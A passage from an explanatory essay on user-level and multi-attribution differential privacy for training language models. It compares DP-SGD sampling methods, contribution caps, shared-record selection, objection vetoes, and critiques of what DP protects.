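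On a public dataset with 763,430 users, the resulting model predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, as often as a model trained without privacy. The guarantee was ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹. Private training took about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users on average instead of 100. The noise has to hide only one user's change, however many users take part, so it affects the average less in a larger round. The same training on 100 million users would give an ε of about 1.2.

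Those were small models of an older type. For a large language model in a data centre, developers can choose between two versions of DP-SGD. Both use a contribution bound, which caps the number of records that training uses from each person.

Sampling by example first selects at most $k$ records from each user, then runs ordinary DP-SGD on those records. It clips each record's gradient separately and adds enough noise to give the desired ε for any group of $k$ records.

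Sampling by user draws whole users. For each user in the batch it takes up to $k$ records, averages their gradients and clips the average to length $C$:

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{M}\left(\sum_{u \in \text{batch}} \text{clip}\Bigl(\frac{1}{|R_u|}\sum_{z \in R_u} g_z,\; C\Bigr) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $R_u$ is the set of records taken from user $u$, $g_z$ is the gradient of record $z$, and $M$ is the expected number of users per batch. Alice's account changes the sum by at most $C$, whether she has 40 posts or 4,000. The program can also select different posts each time it samples her, so all 40 posts may influence the model during training without weakening the guarantee.

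Averaging helps most when a user's records differ from one another. If 16 gradients point in unrelated directions, their average is about a quarter as long as each of them. The developer can then reduce $C$, and with it the noise, while clipping very little. If all 16 point the same way, the average is as long as each gradient and this advantage disappears.

Sampling by example used to seem impractical because δ grows exponentially with the number of records. To get an acceptable δ for 40 records, a developer had to start with a tiny δ for each record and add far more noise. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, showed that most of this noise was unnecessary. The general formula has to cover training procedures in which all 40 records take effect together, but DP-SGD draws each record independently. If each record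 has a 1% chance of being drawn, a batch contains an average of 0.4 of Alice's 40 posts and almost never contains all of them. Their calculation uses the probabilities of drawing 0, 1, 2 or more posts per batch. For a fixed δ, the resulting ε grows almost in proportion to the contribution bound in the settings they plotted. They also proved that no general calculation for this method can give a smaller ε.

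### Two comparisons from 2024

Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on Enron emails, with the sender as the unit, and on book summaries, with the book as the unit. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the perplexity of the resulting models. A perplexity of 30 means that the average uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token is the same as in a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

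| User-level ε | Emails, by example | Emails, by user | Books, by example | Books, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Sampling by user was better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the differences are tiny. Privacy mattered much more than the sampling method. Without clipping noise, and with ten records per sender, perplexity on the emails was about 19 for either method. Sampling by example needs fewer changes to existing software, which may well outweigh a difference of 0.2.

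The best contribution bound for sampling by example depended on ε. At ε = 1, five emails per sender gave better results than two or ten, but at ε = 8, ten was best. Chua and colleagues report that more records per user always helped when sampling by user, but in their figures for the email data, five emails per sender gave worse results than two.

Charles and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, fine-tuning a model with 350 million parameters. One dataset contained about 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The other contained 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, each again treated as one user. They gave both methods the same amount of computation. On Stack Overflow, sampling by user did at least as well in every setting, with the largest advantage at small ε and large amounts of computation. It also did better in many settings on the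 news articles. Private fine-tuning with either method improved on the original model.

Their results also show that, when sampling by user with limited computation at ε = 4, it was better to increase the number of users per batch to about 512 before taking more than one record from each. Earlier federated learning experiments on the Stack Overflow data had used 1,000 users with 256 records each. In a data centre, 4,096 users with 64 records each gave better results for about the same computation.

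The reported ε values are suitable for comparing methods, but not as privacy guarantees for real people. The calculations assume the data was drawn at random, when the program actually shuffled it. For the news articles, they also assume ten times as many users as there were. Charles and colleagues disclose both assumptions and warn against using the first to report guarantees for sensitive data.

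### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, a summary by Ganesh and Charles (2025) for Google's research blog, describes the exceptions differently. It says that on the news articles, sampling by user did worse when they wanted more privacy or used little computation. The 2024 version of the paper also reports worse results with little computation, but it lists small ε, which means stronger privacy, among the cases where sampling by user did especially well. A developer with strict privacy requirements should therefore probably test both sampling methods.

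A recent improvement comes from choosing better public data. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, used some of the private data to learn which mixture of 16 public text sources would best prepare a model for that data. They then trained a model from scratch on that mixture and fine-tuned it on the remaining private data. No user appeared in both parts of the private data, so the overall ε was the larger of the two parts' values rather than their sum.

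They tested this on about 80,000 emails from 148 Enron senders with a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At ε = 1, perplexity was 16.78, compared with 19.88 when they mixed the public sources equally. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Chua and colleagues, who prepared the emails differently and used another model. The result improved as they increased the share of private emails used to choose the public mixture, instead of for fine-tuning, from 10% to 30%. So a developer with few users may gain more from using their emails to choose public text than from training on the emails.

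This approach is useful, but it shifts learning to data that no guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues used public-domain and openly licensed text. If a developer used scraped web pages instead, the first stage could include Alice's public posts, which a user-level guarantee for the second stage would not cover.

Theoretical work suggests that user-level DP need not be as demanding as protecting many separate records. Ghazi and colleagues proved that when each user has $m$ records, the number of users needed because of privacy falls by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m}$ for a wide range of tasks. With 16 records each, privacy would require about a quarter as many users. But their general method is computationally inefficient and assumes that all records come from the same distribution.

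More practical methods use agreement among users to reduce the noise needed. Chua and colleagues examined one that needs less noise if most users' averaged gradients are close together. It would beat ordinary sampling by user only if the distance between these gradients were less than about a tenth of the clipping length. In both of their datasets, the distance was about as large as the clipping length, so the method offered no advantage.

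### Choosing how much of a person counts

A contribution bound limits how many of a person's records enter training and discards the rest. If a developer keeps ten of Alice's 40 posts, a record-level ε of 0.1 gives her a user-level ε of 1. The other 30 posts never enter training, so they need no protection. With a bound of one, record-level and user-level DP are the same. Nothing about Alice makes ten the right number, and another developer could keep 20 of her posts and also describe the result as user-level DP.

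*Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) describes the choice of bound as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low bound biases the result by leaving out much of what prolific users wrote, while a high bound makes the result noisier. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simple count, such as the number of posts about the town's buses, with at most $c$ posts counted per resident. The noise usually added to such a count has an average size of $c/\varepsilon$. Raising $c$ by one recovers one post from every resident who wrote more than $c$ but adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the average noise, so it is worthwhile as long as more than $1/\varepsilon$ residents are above the bound.

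With ε = 0.1, that means more than ten residents. If Alice wrote 40 posts about the buses and nobody else wrote more than five, the best bound is at most five, so at least 35 of her posts don't count. If 20 of her neighbours had also written 40 each, all of hers would count. How much of Alice's data counts as her contribution depends on how much other people wrote.

Training a language model may call for a stricter bound. When Charles and colleagues sampled by example, the best bounds were 128 records per user for Stack Overflow and 16 for the news articles, both close to the median number of records per user. Even if every Stack Overflow user had reached the bound, at most 44 million of the 136 million posts would have remained. The bounds excluded more than two thirds of the posts and about 80% or more of the news articles. The privacy guarantee is valid, but it applies to a model trained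 on a minority of the data.

The other extreme, limiting each person to one record, is usually too strict. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that keeping several records per user often makes the training data larger and more varied, and that with more data a developer can use less noise for the same protection.

Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, argue that setting the bound requires judgments that DP was supposed to make unnecessary. The bound itself can leak information. If a developer sets it to the largest number of posts by any user, and Alice wrote the most, publishing it reveals how many she wrote. Private methods for estimating a median avoid this, but an analyst who looks at the data and picks a sensible number undermines the formal guarantee. I don't expect such a number to reveal much in most cases, but that is also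 a judgment from outside the theory.

A contribution bound also requires the developer to know which records come from the same person. Amin and colleagues note that this conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary, because the developer must store identifiers it could otherwise delete. They add that people who often change identifiers to protect their privacy can get the least protection. If Alice had published her 40 posts from 40 accounts, a user-level ε of 0.1 would again give her only ε = 4, the factor of 55 from the table.

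The bound reduces the influence of prolific users. If Alice is the only person who writes about her town's history, discarding 30 of her posts may remove most of what the model could have learned about it. The developer also decides which ten remain. When Chua and colleagues sampled by example, they got the best results on Enron by keeping each sender's longest emails, which may not be the ones the sender would choose. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a prolific user's records less weight instead of discarding everything above a threshold.

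If the developer sets a high bound for sampling by example, the large amount of noise needed to hide the most prolific users also makes it harder for the model to learn from everyone else. Someone with two posts gets stronger protection than the stated ε guarantees, but the model may learn almost nothing from them.

Unusual contributors can lose their influence even if they write an average amount. Some methods reduce the noise they need by filtering out users whose data lie far from everyone else's, who might be the only speakers of a dialect. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, points out that this can discard rare users who contribute significantly to the true average. Lowy's method for estimating an average filters only half of the users, to find a rough centre, then pulls outliers in the other half closer to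 that centre without removing them. This achieves the best possible accuracy up to logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that every user has the same number of records, all from one distribution, which wouldn't be true of the dialect speakers.

User-level DP also covers only what the developer attributes to Alice's account. The other 20 records about her may come from 20 different accounts. If ε = 0.1 and adjacent datasets may differ in the entire content of one account, removing all 60 records takes 21 steps, one for her account and one for each of the others. The group ε is then 2.1 and the factor is about 8, compared with 403 for record-level DP. This calculation still assumes that each record has a single owner, an assumption that *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) drops.

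## Records that concern several people at once

Bob's photo shows both Bob and Alice, so a rule that gives each record a single owner leaves one of them out. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) let a record belong to everyone it concerns, a setting they call multi-attribution. They treat the training data as a hypergraph, a network in which an edge can join any number of nodes instead of exactly two. Each person is a node, and each record is an edge that joins everyone it belongs to. The photo is an edge between Bob and Alice, and the club's minutes are a single edge that joins every member they mention.

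Their main example is a collection of emails. If Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery, the email reveals something about Bob. User-level DP normally treats it as Alice's because she sent it, so a guarantee for everything Bob sent doesn't cover it. If the developer attributes every email to its sender and all its recipients, the email counts as Bob's too.

### What each guarantee promises Alice

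Let the dataset be a list of pairs $(x_i, e_i)$, where $x_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $e_i$ is the set of people it belongs to. Ganesh and colleagues compare three guarantees, which differ in what counts as adjacent datasets:

- Edge-data DP: the content of one record differs.
- Fixed-graph DP: the content of every record that belongs to one person may differ, but each record still belongs to the same people.
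- Node DP: one of the datasets lacks a person and every record that belongs to that person.

In symbols, two datasets are adjacent under fixed-graph DP if there is a person $u$ such that

$$e_i = e'_i \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad x_i = x'_i \ \text{ whenever } u \notin e_i$$

and under node DP if $D' = \{(x_i, e_i) \in D : u \notin e_i\}$, or the same with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. For a collection of emails, this is what Alice gets:

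| Guarantee | The model would have come out nearly the same if | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-data DP | any one email had said something else | Anything that many of her emails reveal, such as her religion |
| Fixed-graph DP | every email she sent or received had said something else | Whom she emailed and how often, and what other people's emails reveal about her |
| Node DP | she and all those emails had never been in the data | What other people's emails reveal about her |

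Edge-data DP is ordinary record-level DP and ignores the network. Fixed-graph DP is the same as user-level DP if every record has one owner. Attributing a record to more people strengthens the guarantee, because more pairs of datasets become adjacent. With ε = 0.1 for each account, removing all 60 records that Alice made or that mention or show her took 21 steps, and the factor was about 8. If the developer attributes all 60 to Alice, removing them takes one step and the factor is 1.105. Removing the three records about her move to Lisbon also takes only one step.

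(In their calculations, Ganesh and colleagues blank out a person's records instead of replacing the text, so a promise about replaced text would need roughly twice the stated ε.)

Fixed-graph DP treats the links between people as known, so it doesn't hide the fact that Alice exchanged 30 emails with a cancer clinic, which is revealing whatever the emails said. Node DP would hide such links, but it is very hard to achieve. Existing methods solve an optimisation problem with one variable per edge just to count the edges in a hypergraph, and training would require something similar for every weight at every step. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026), which studies node DP for ordinary networks, still describes it as lacking strong algorithms.

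Ganesh and colleagues give two reasons for using fixed-graph DP. First, protecting all the content of Alice's emails is already a substantial promise. Second, their method uses the links only to select which records to train on, without looking at the content, so the links could leak only through the selection. The cases they know of in which the selection breaks node DP are "extremely brittle", but they leave open whether a practical attack exists.

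The second reason is convincing for language models. If the training text includes an email's address lines, they are part of the email's content, so fixed-graph DP protects them too.

### Nodes and edges in research on networks

The terms "edge DP" and "node DP" come from work on publishing statistics about networks, such as how many friends people have. An early example is a 2013 paper by Kasiviswanathan and others, which *Learning Privately from Graphs* cites for the definition of edge DP. According to the survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021), edge DP protects a relationship between two people, while node DP protects a person's existence and all of that person's relationships. *N2E* (2025) points out that node DP even hides how many people the network contains.

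Node DP is much more demanding because one person can greatly change a network. *SoK* (2022), another survey, illustrates this with triangles, groups of three people who all know each other. A newcomer to a network of $n$ people can add up to $n(n-1)/2$ triangles. In a town of 1,000 people who all know each other, that is 499,500, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. If nobody may have more than ten friends, the newcomer adds at most 45. Ganesh and colleagues likewise cap the number of records per person.

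Edge DP is easy to confuse with edge-data DP, but they protect different things. In a social network, the secret is usually whether two people are connected, so edge DP lets a connection appear or disappear and keeps everything known about the people fixed. Edge-data DP keeps the connections fixed and lets the content of one record change. Fixed-graph DP also keeps the connections fixed, so it doesn't hide whether two people are connected.

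### One person's data at several organisations

In federated learning, where the data stay with whoever holds them, one person's records may be spread over several holders. Marathe and Kanani, in *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, call that person a data subject. They argue that neither protecting single items nor single participants is enough to protect a subject. Suppose two hospitals train a model together and both have treated Alice for asthma. Protecting one item hides one entry in her file. Protecting one participant hides everything at one hospital, including the records of thousands of other patients, but Alice's diagnosis is also recorded at the other hospital. Subject-level differential privacy protects all of Alice's entries at both hospitals as one unit.

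Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this situation in *ULDP-FL*. They first calculated what would happen if the hospitals relied on group privacy. In a typical training run, a record-level ε of 2.85 became 2,100 for 32 records and 11,400 for 64, with δ fixed at 0.00001. The tighter calculation in Charles and colleagues (2024) would give much smaller numbers. The ULDP-FL method clips the change that each person's records make at each organisation, using weights that limit the person's total effect. Alice's two hospitals could each get half of the permitted length, or the one with more of her records could get a larger share. Cryptography keeps the organisations from learning how many of her records the others hold.

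This solves a different problem from the one Bob's photo raises, because Kato and colleagues assume that every record belongs to one person. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026), which combines record-level and user-level guarantees, makes the same assumption and leaves joint ownership for future work. In principle, a fixed-graph guarantee could also cover records at several organisations, but somebody would have to know, for example, which patients two hospitals have in common.

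### Choosing which shared records to keep

Sampling by user, which clips the average of each person's gradients, doesn't work with shared records. If Bob's photo goes into both his average and Alice's, changing Alice's data also changes Bob's average and the average of everyone else who shares a record with her. Ganesh and colleagues therefore cap the number of records per person at $k$ and then sample by example.

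With single owners, capping is easy, because each person's records can be cut to $k$ separately. With shared records, keeping Bob's photo uses up one of Bob's places and one of Alice's. To keep as many records as possible, the developer has to solve

$$\max \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i:\, u \in e_i} z_i \le k \ \text{ for every person } u, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if record $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

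The proof uses a well-known hard puzzle, the independent set problem. Some dots are joined by lines, and the goal is to find the largest set of dots in which no two are joined. In the proof, each dot represents a record, and each line represents a person who appears in the two records at its ends. With a cap of one record per person, the developer can keep two records only if they have no person in common, which means no line joins their dots. Anyone who could always find the largest permitted set of records could therefore solve the puzzle. Even getting within a fixed percentage of the best answer is hard in general.

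Ganesh and colleagues use a simple greedy method instead. It sorts the records by how many people they belong to, starting with the fewest, and goes through the list once. It keeps a record unless one of its people has already reached the cap. Their paper illustrates the setting with five emails:

| Email | Sender | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 2 | Alice | Bob and Carol |
| 3 | Bob | Dave |
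| 4 | Carol | Bob |
| 5 | Dave | Carol |

Email 2 involves three people, so it goes to the end of the list. With a cap of two emails per person, the method keeps emails 1 and 3, which brings Bob to his limit. It then rejects email 4, keeps email 5, and rejects email 2, since Bob is in both rejected emails. No other choice could keep more than three emails, because Bob is in four of the five and at most two of those can stay.

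The greedy method can also keep fewer emails than the cap allows. With a cap of one, it keeps emails 1 and 5 if it starts with email 1. If it starts with email 4, it keeps only that email, because Bob and Carol have then reached the cap and every other email involves at least one of them.

In the same example, if Alice and her two emails had never existed, the method with a cap of two would have kept emails 3, 4 and 5. So whether the model trains on Carol's email to Bob depends on whether Alice wrote to Bob. Noise meant to hide two records would largely hide this swap. In a large network, however, one swap can lead to another, and there is no obvious limit to how many records Alice's presence might add or remove, so the method has no general node DP guarantee.

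The greedy method also has to process the records one after another, which takes too long for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* describes a version that can run on many computers at once. In each round, the program proposes records for each person below the cap, up to the number that person can still have. It keeps a record only if it proposed that record for all of the record's people in the same round. By default, it chooses the proposals from one random ranking of all the records.

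### What a cap costs

Ganesh and colleagues tested their approach on the abstracts of 1.9 million scientific papers from the website arXiv, treating each paper's authors as the people its abstract concerns. They used about 1.7 million of these for training. The dataset was small enough that they could also compute the best possible selection for caps of two and three, but the program did not finish for higher caps.

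| Cap | Papers kept by the greedy method | Largest possible number | Greedy share of the training papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 | 22% |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 | 28% |

The greedy method found almost 99% of the papers that the best selection would have kept, so NP-hardness hardly matters here. The cap itself removed far more papers. It discarded about 78% of the training papers when each author could have two, and about 72% when each could have three.

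The loss is probably worse when a few people appear in many of the records. The method was tested on artificial networks with a million records, where each person appeared in eight records on average and the cap was one record per person. It kept only about a third as many records when a few people dominated as when the records were spread evenly. Email and group photos are probably closer to the uneven case.

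Ganesh and colleagues then trained a very small language model to fill in missing words in the abstracts, with ε between 4 and 64. They got better results if the greedy method went through the list again and added second copies of papers whose authors still had room. At a cap of two, this increased the training set from 370,019 items to 442,902. The copies contain nothing new, but a larger set allows less noise for the same ε. (The noise levels assumed larger batches than the program actually used. This is common in research, but it means that the trained models did not have the stated guarantees.)

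Since the greedy method starts with the records that have the fewest people, it favours papers by one or two authors. The resulting model was noticeably worse than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen papers with the same noise. The difference was comparable to reducing ε by a factor of at least 1.4. Papers with more authors than the median were at least as useful as random ones, so the method tends to discard good training data. Ganesh and colleagues tried to correct this by alternating between papers with few and many authors. This didn't help on the arXiv data, because the selections were smaller and needed more noise, but it did help on an artificial classification task.

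A training set selected this way would contain few conversations between ten people, which differ from conversations between two in more than length. A small model that fills in missing words is a poor test of whether that shortage matters.

Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, made the test harder by leaving out all papers with a single author. A cap of two, with copies allowed, then left about 300,000 items. Their method makes the noise in one training step partly cancel the noise in earlier ones, which works best if no person's records come up too often. The program therefore skips a record if it has drawn another record with any of the same people within the last few steps. This gave better models than DP-SGD for ε of 2 or more, but worse ones at ε = 1.

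An older method of combining such noise with random sampling divides people into groups and uses each group's records in turn. When people share records, this method has to discard every record whose people are in different groups. If each pair of people shares one record and there are eight groups, only about an eighth of the records remain.

### When one person objects

Caps and noise protect everyone, including people who never make a request, whereas an objection comes from one person who wants to be left out entirely. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* allows a different cap for each person. A cap of zero for Alice would remove every record associated with her, so she could in effect veto the use of Bob's photo and the club's minutes.

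If a share $p$ of people object, independently of one another, and any one person can veto a record, then a record with $m$ people survives only if none of them objects. The chance of losing it is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

| People in the record | 1% object | 5% object | 20% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |

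If 5% of people objected, independently of one another, and a single objection removed a photo, a developer would lose 14% of photos with three people and 40% of those with ten. Most of the people in the lost photos would not have objected.

Assuming that people object independently probably overstates the loss. Friends and colleagues often have similar views, and news of the objection form may spread through a whole club. At the extreme, if either everyone in a record objects or nobody does, the developer loses only 5% of records, however many people each record concerns. Real losses are likely to fall between these two estimates. On the other hand, a person who appears in thousands of records removes them all with one objection. In the five-email example, an objection by Bob would leave only Dave's email to Carol.

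For small groups, even the pessimistic figures for vetoes are lower than the losses from the caps on the arXiv papers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a cap comes with a guarantee for everyone, while a veto helps only those who use it. Still, it suggests that a developer who can accept the losses from user-level DP for shared records can also accept those from honouring objections to three-person photos.

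### Veto, author's choice or redaction

Researchers have long studied similar disputes on social networks, usually about who may see a photo. *When Forcing Collaboration is the Most Sensible Choice* explains that the person who decides whether to upload a photo is not the one whose privacy suffers, and that most platforms have no tools for asking those affected for approval. In *Photo privacy conflicts in social media*, Such, Porter and colleagues surveyed 496 uploaders and 537 people with a stake in photos that others had uploaded, to find out how common and how serious these conflicts are.

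The main argument for a veto is that Bob has little reason to think about what a model might learn about Alice from his photo. A veto is also easier to justify for AI training than for a social network, where it would stop Bob's friends from seeing the photo. If Alice vetoes its use in training, Bob keeps the photo, his friends can still look at it, and the model is almost exactly as good without it. Bob therefore loses almost nothing, unless he particularly wants to contribute.

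The loss to everyone else can be larger. A politician could remove every critical article from the training data, and a single member could remove a club's entire history. Developers could exempt journalism and public roles, but then someone has to decide what counts as either. Vetoes are also most likely to remove records that concern many people, which the greedy method already tends to discard.

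Letting the author decide avoids these problems. The developer doesn't need to know who is in a photo, and nobody can suppress what others write about them. Meta's form uses this rule, except that it goes by the account rather than the author. The rule works well for a newspaper article or a memoir, where giving the subject a veto would amount to censorship. But it works badly when a distant acquaintance posts a photo of Alice in hospital, because Alice has no say even though she has the strongest interest in the photo.

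Redaction tries to satisfy both sides by removing only Alice's part, such as by blurring her face or cutting the passage about her from the minutes. Unlike with a veto, the loss doesn't grow with the size of the group. If ten members each take up a tenth of the minutes and 5% of people object, the developer loses on average 5% of the text, whereas a veto would remove 40% of all such minutes. Redaction also fits the GDPR better than a veto, since only the passages about Alice are her personal data.

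Redaction works only if the information about one person can be separated from the information about the others. "Alice and Erin have stopped speaking to each other" concerns both sisters equally, so cutting it for one removes it for the other. If Bob and a friend are always seen together, blurring the friend's face in a photo of the two hides very little, because viewers can guess who is next to Bob. The developer also needs a program that can find everything about Alice in a text, which is harder than deciding whether to delete the whole text.

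Other rules fall in between. *Implement Collaborative Privacy Management for Shared Data in Social Networks* summarises a model by Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen that resolves conflicts by voting and by scores for how sensitive an item is. A majority vote would preserve far more data than a veto. If each photo shows three people and 5% of people object, a majority objects to only 0.7% of photos. But Alice's objection would succeed only if at least one of the other two people also objected, which happens about one time in ten.

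A compromise seems better based on how sensitive a record is than on the number of votes. A developer could give everyone a veto over photos and private messages, redact long documents that mention many people, and let authors decide about published writing. This would be more complicated than Meta's rule, and people would still disagree about borderline cases such as a personal blog. But unlike a rule based only on accounts, it would consider who could be harmed.

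### When nobody knows whom a record concerns

All of these methods, including the veto, require a list of the people each record belongs to. An email's sender and recipients are easy to identify, but a photo doesn't come with the names of the people in it. In a footnote, Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be difficult to use when someone would first have to identify faces. They suggest assuming that each person appears in a limited number of records, or going back to assigning each record a single owner. The assumption may be false for someone who appears in hundreds of photos, and assigning a single owner would again treat Bob's photo as belonging only to him.

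Face recognition could complete the list, but only by building an intrusive file on everyone. Even with email, the list shows who is in contact with whom, so Ganesh and colleagues say it should stay confidential. Kato and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by assuming the organisations have already matched their records for each person.

If the developer leaves Alice off the list for a record, the guarantee for her doesn't cover that record, and she has no way of noticing. If the developer lists people who have nothing to do with a record, the record still counts toward their caps, so more data is lost.

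Gossip is even harder to handle, because a perfect list of senders and recipients still leaves out the person the messages are about. In Brown and colleagues' divorce example, multi-attribution counts the friend's question about custody as the woman's too, because he sent it to her. But his later message about her to somebody else is attributed only to him and its recipient, so fixed-graph DP's guarantee for the woman doesn't cover it.

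The guarantees for other people may still give Alice some protection. Suppose ten emails between her friends mention her asthma, none of them to or from her, and ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. If Bob sent or received all ten, multi-attribution assigns them all to him, so one step covers them and the factor is 1.105. If emails were attributed only to their senders, and ten different friends had written these to Bob, covering them would take ten steps. Multi-attribution also needs ten steps if the emails passed between ten separate pairs of people, and the factor is then 2.7.

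## What other people's data reveal about a person

Suppose a developer removes all 60 records that Alice made or that mention or show her. Erin's genetic record is still in the training data, and so are the records of Alice's neighbours. Anyone who knows that Erin is Alice's sister, or that Alice lives in the town, can still use the model to learn something about Alice. The inventors of differential privacy (DP) encountered this problem before they settled on a definition, and it largely explains why they chose the guarantee that DP provides.

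### Terry Gross's height and the smoking study

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database cannot meet this goal in general. In their example, the exact height of the American radio host Terry Gross is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height. With the database, they can calculate it, even if none of the data is about her.

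The proof extends this to almost any secret and any published result that people can't guess beforehand. An informant who knows both can give a hint that is worthless on its own but reveals the secret to anyone who has the result. For example, the hint could be "Alice has asthma if and only if the number of cyclists in the town is even". For a longer secret, let $y$ be the secret written in bits and $r$ a random-looking string of bits computed from the published results. The hint is

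$$z = y \oplus r$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $y$ for which $r$ has a 1. Anyone who has the results can compute $r$ and flip the same bits back. Adding noise to the results doesn't prevent this, because the informant can use an error-correcting code so that approximate results are good enough.

Dwork and Naor concede that such an informant is "arguably contrived", but they argue that the obstacle to privacy is the usefulness of the published statistic. Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended recipient has the key. The legitimate reader of a published statistic can also be the attacker, so the statistic can't inform the reader without informing the attacker.

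DP's promise therefore compares the risk to a person if she is in the database with the risk to her if she is not. As Dwork and Smith (2009) explain in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, it does not compare what an attacker believes before and after seeing the results. An attacker can learn Terry Gross's height whether or not she is in the database, so her taking part hardly adds to the risk. Similarly, an insurer who consulted the database would be about equally likely to cover her with or without her data.

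In a summary of *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) discuss the usual example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer. Readers of the study should raise their estimate of the cancer risk of every smoker they know, including smokers who did not take part. Few people would call this a violation of privacy, because the readers have learned about smoking and not about a particular smoker. If differential privacy prevented such conclusions, there would be no reason to do the study.

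More detailed predictions are harder to accept. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) consider a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from a photo of their face. Even if the researchers who built it had trained it with differential privacy (DP), an attacker could use it on anyone whose photo they had. One person's refusal to take part in the study would protect nobody, since DP ensures that each participant has little effect on the model. A person worried about such a model would have to persuade other people to refuse too. An objection form has the same limit, because it can remove only Alice's own influence.

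### The "No Free Lunch" argument

In "No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that DP compares the wrong two datasets. Tschantz and colleagues quote the main passages in a history of the dispute. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A definition of privacy should hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data.
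2. A person's participation can change other people's records.
3. DP hides the effect of the person's own records and leaves everyone else's as they are.
4. DP therefore hides all the evidence only if the records are independent of one another.
5. In social networks and many other datasets they are not, so DP doesn't give people enough privacy there.

Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends on the network. Even node DP, which compares the network with one that lacks Bob and all his links, includes the link between Alice and Charlie in both versions. The guarantee therefore doesn't include that link in Bob's contribution, even though it exists only because he joined.

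Similarly, removing Alice's account leaves Dave's repost of her news about Lisbon in the dataset, so the result differs from the dataset that would exist if she had never joined.

The second and third steps are hard to deny, so the argument depends mostly on the first. Kifer and Machanavajjhala themselves wrote that it is difficult to say in general what counts as evidence of participation. Taken literally, it includes everything a person ever caused. If Alice and Charlie later married and had children, the children's records would be evidence that Bob had once joined a social network. Nobody could hide all of this evidence without hiding most of the data. A narrower version, covering only what an observer could plausibly trace back to Bob, is more attractive but would require a model of how people influence one another.

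Their position became more careful. In 2012, they wrote that privacy definitions without assumptions are "a myth". A 2014 version says that, by their definition of privacy, some DP algorithms leak too much when records are correlated. This is correct and consistent with what DP promises.

### Dependent differential privacy and McSherry's reply

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, made the stronger claim that DP's guarantees are valid only if the records are independent. In their simplest example, a database holds one number for each of two people:

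$$x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,u$$

where $x_1$ and $u$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The database publishes the sum $x_1 + x_2$ with enough noise to hide a change of 1, which gives ε-DP. If somebody changes $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $x_2$ alone, the sum rises by 1, and the noise hides this as intended. But an attacker who knows how the numbers are related expects $x_2$ to be 0.5 higher as well when $x_1$ is 1. The two possibilities now differ by 1.5, so the limit on what the attacker learns about the first person rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{1.5\varepsilon}$. For ε = 2, that is a factor of about 20 instead of 7.4.

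Their alternative, dependent differential privacy, adds more noise to cover such relationships. In this example, the first person would need 50% more noise. An older method multiplied the noise by the number of correlated records, which often made the results useless. Dependent DP instead uses the strength of each relationship, which the developer has to know. Overestimating the strength is safe but reduces accuracy, while underestimating it weakens the privacy guarantee.

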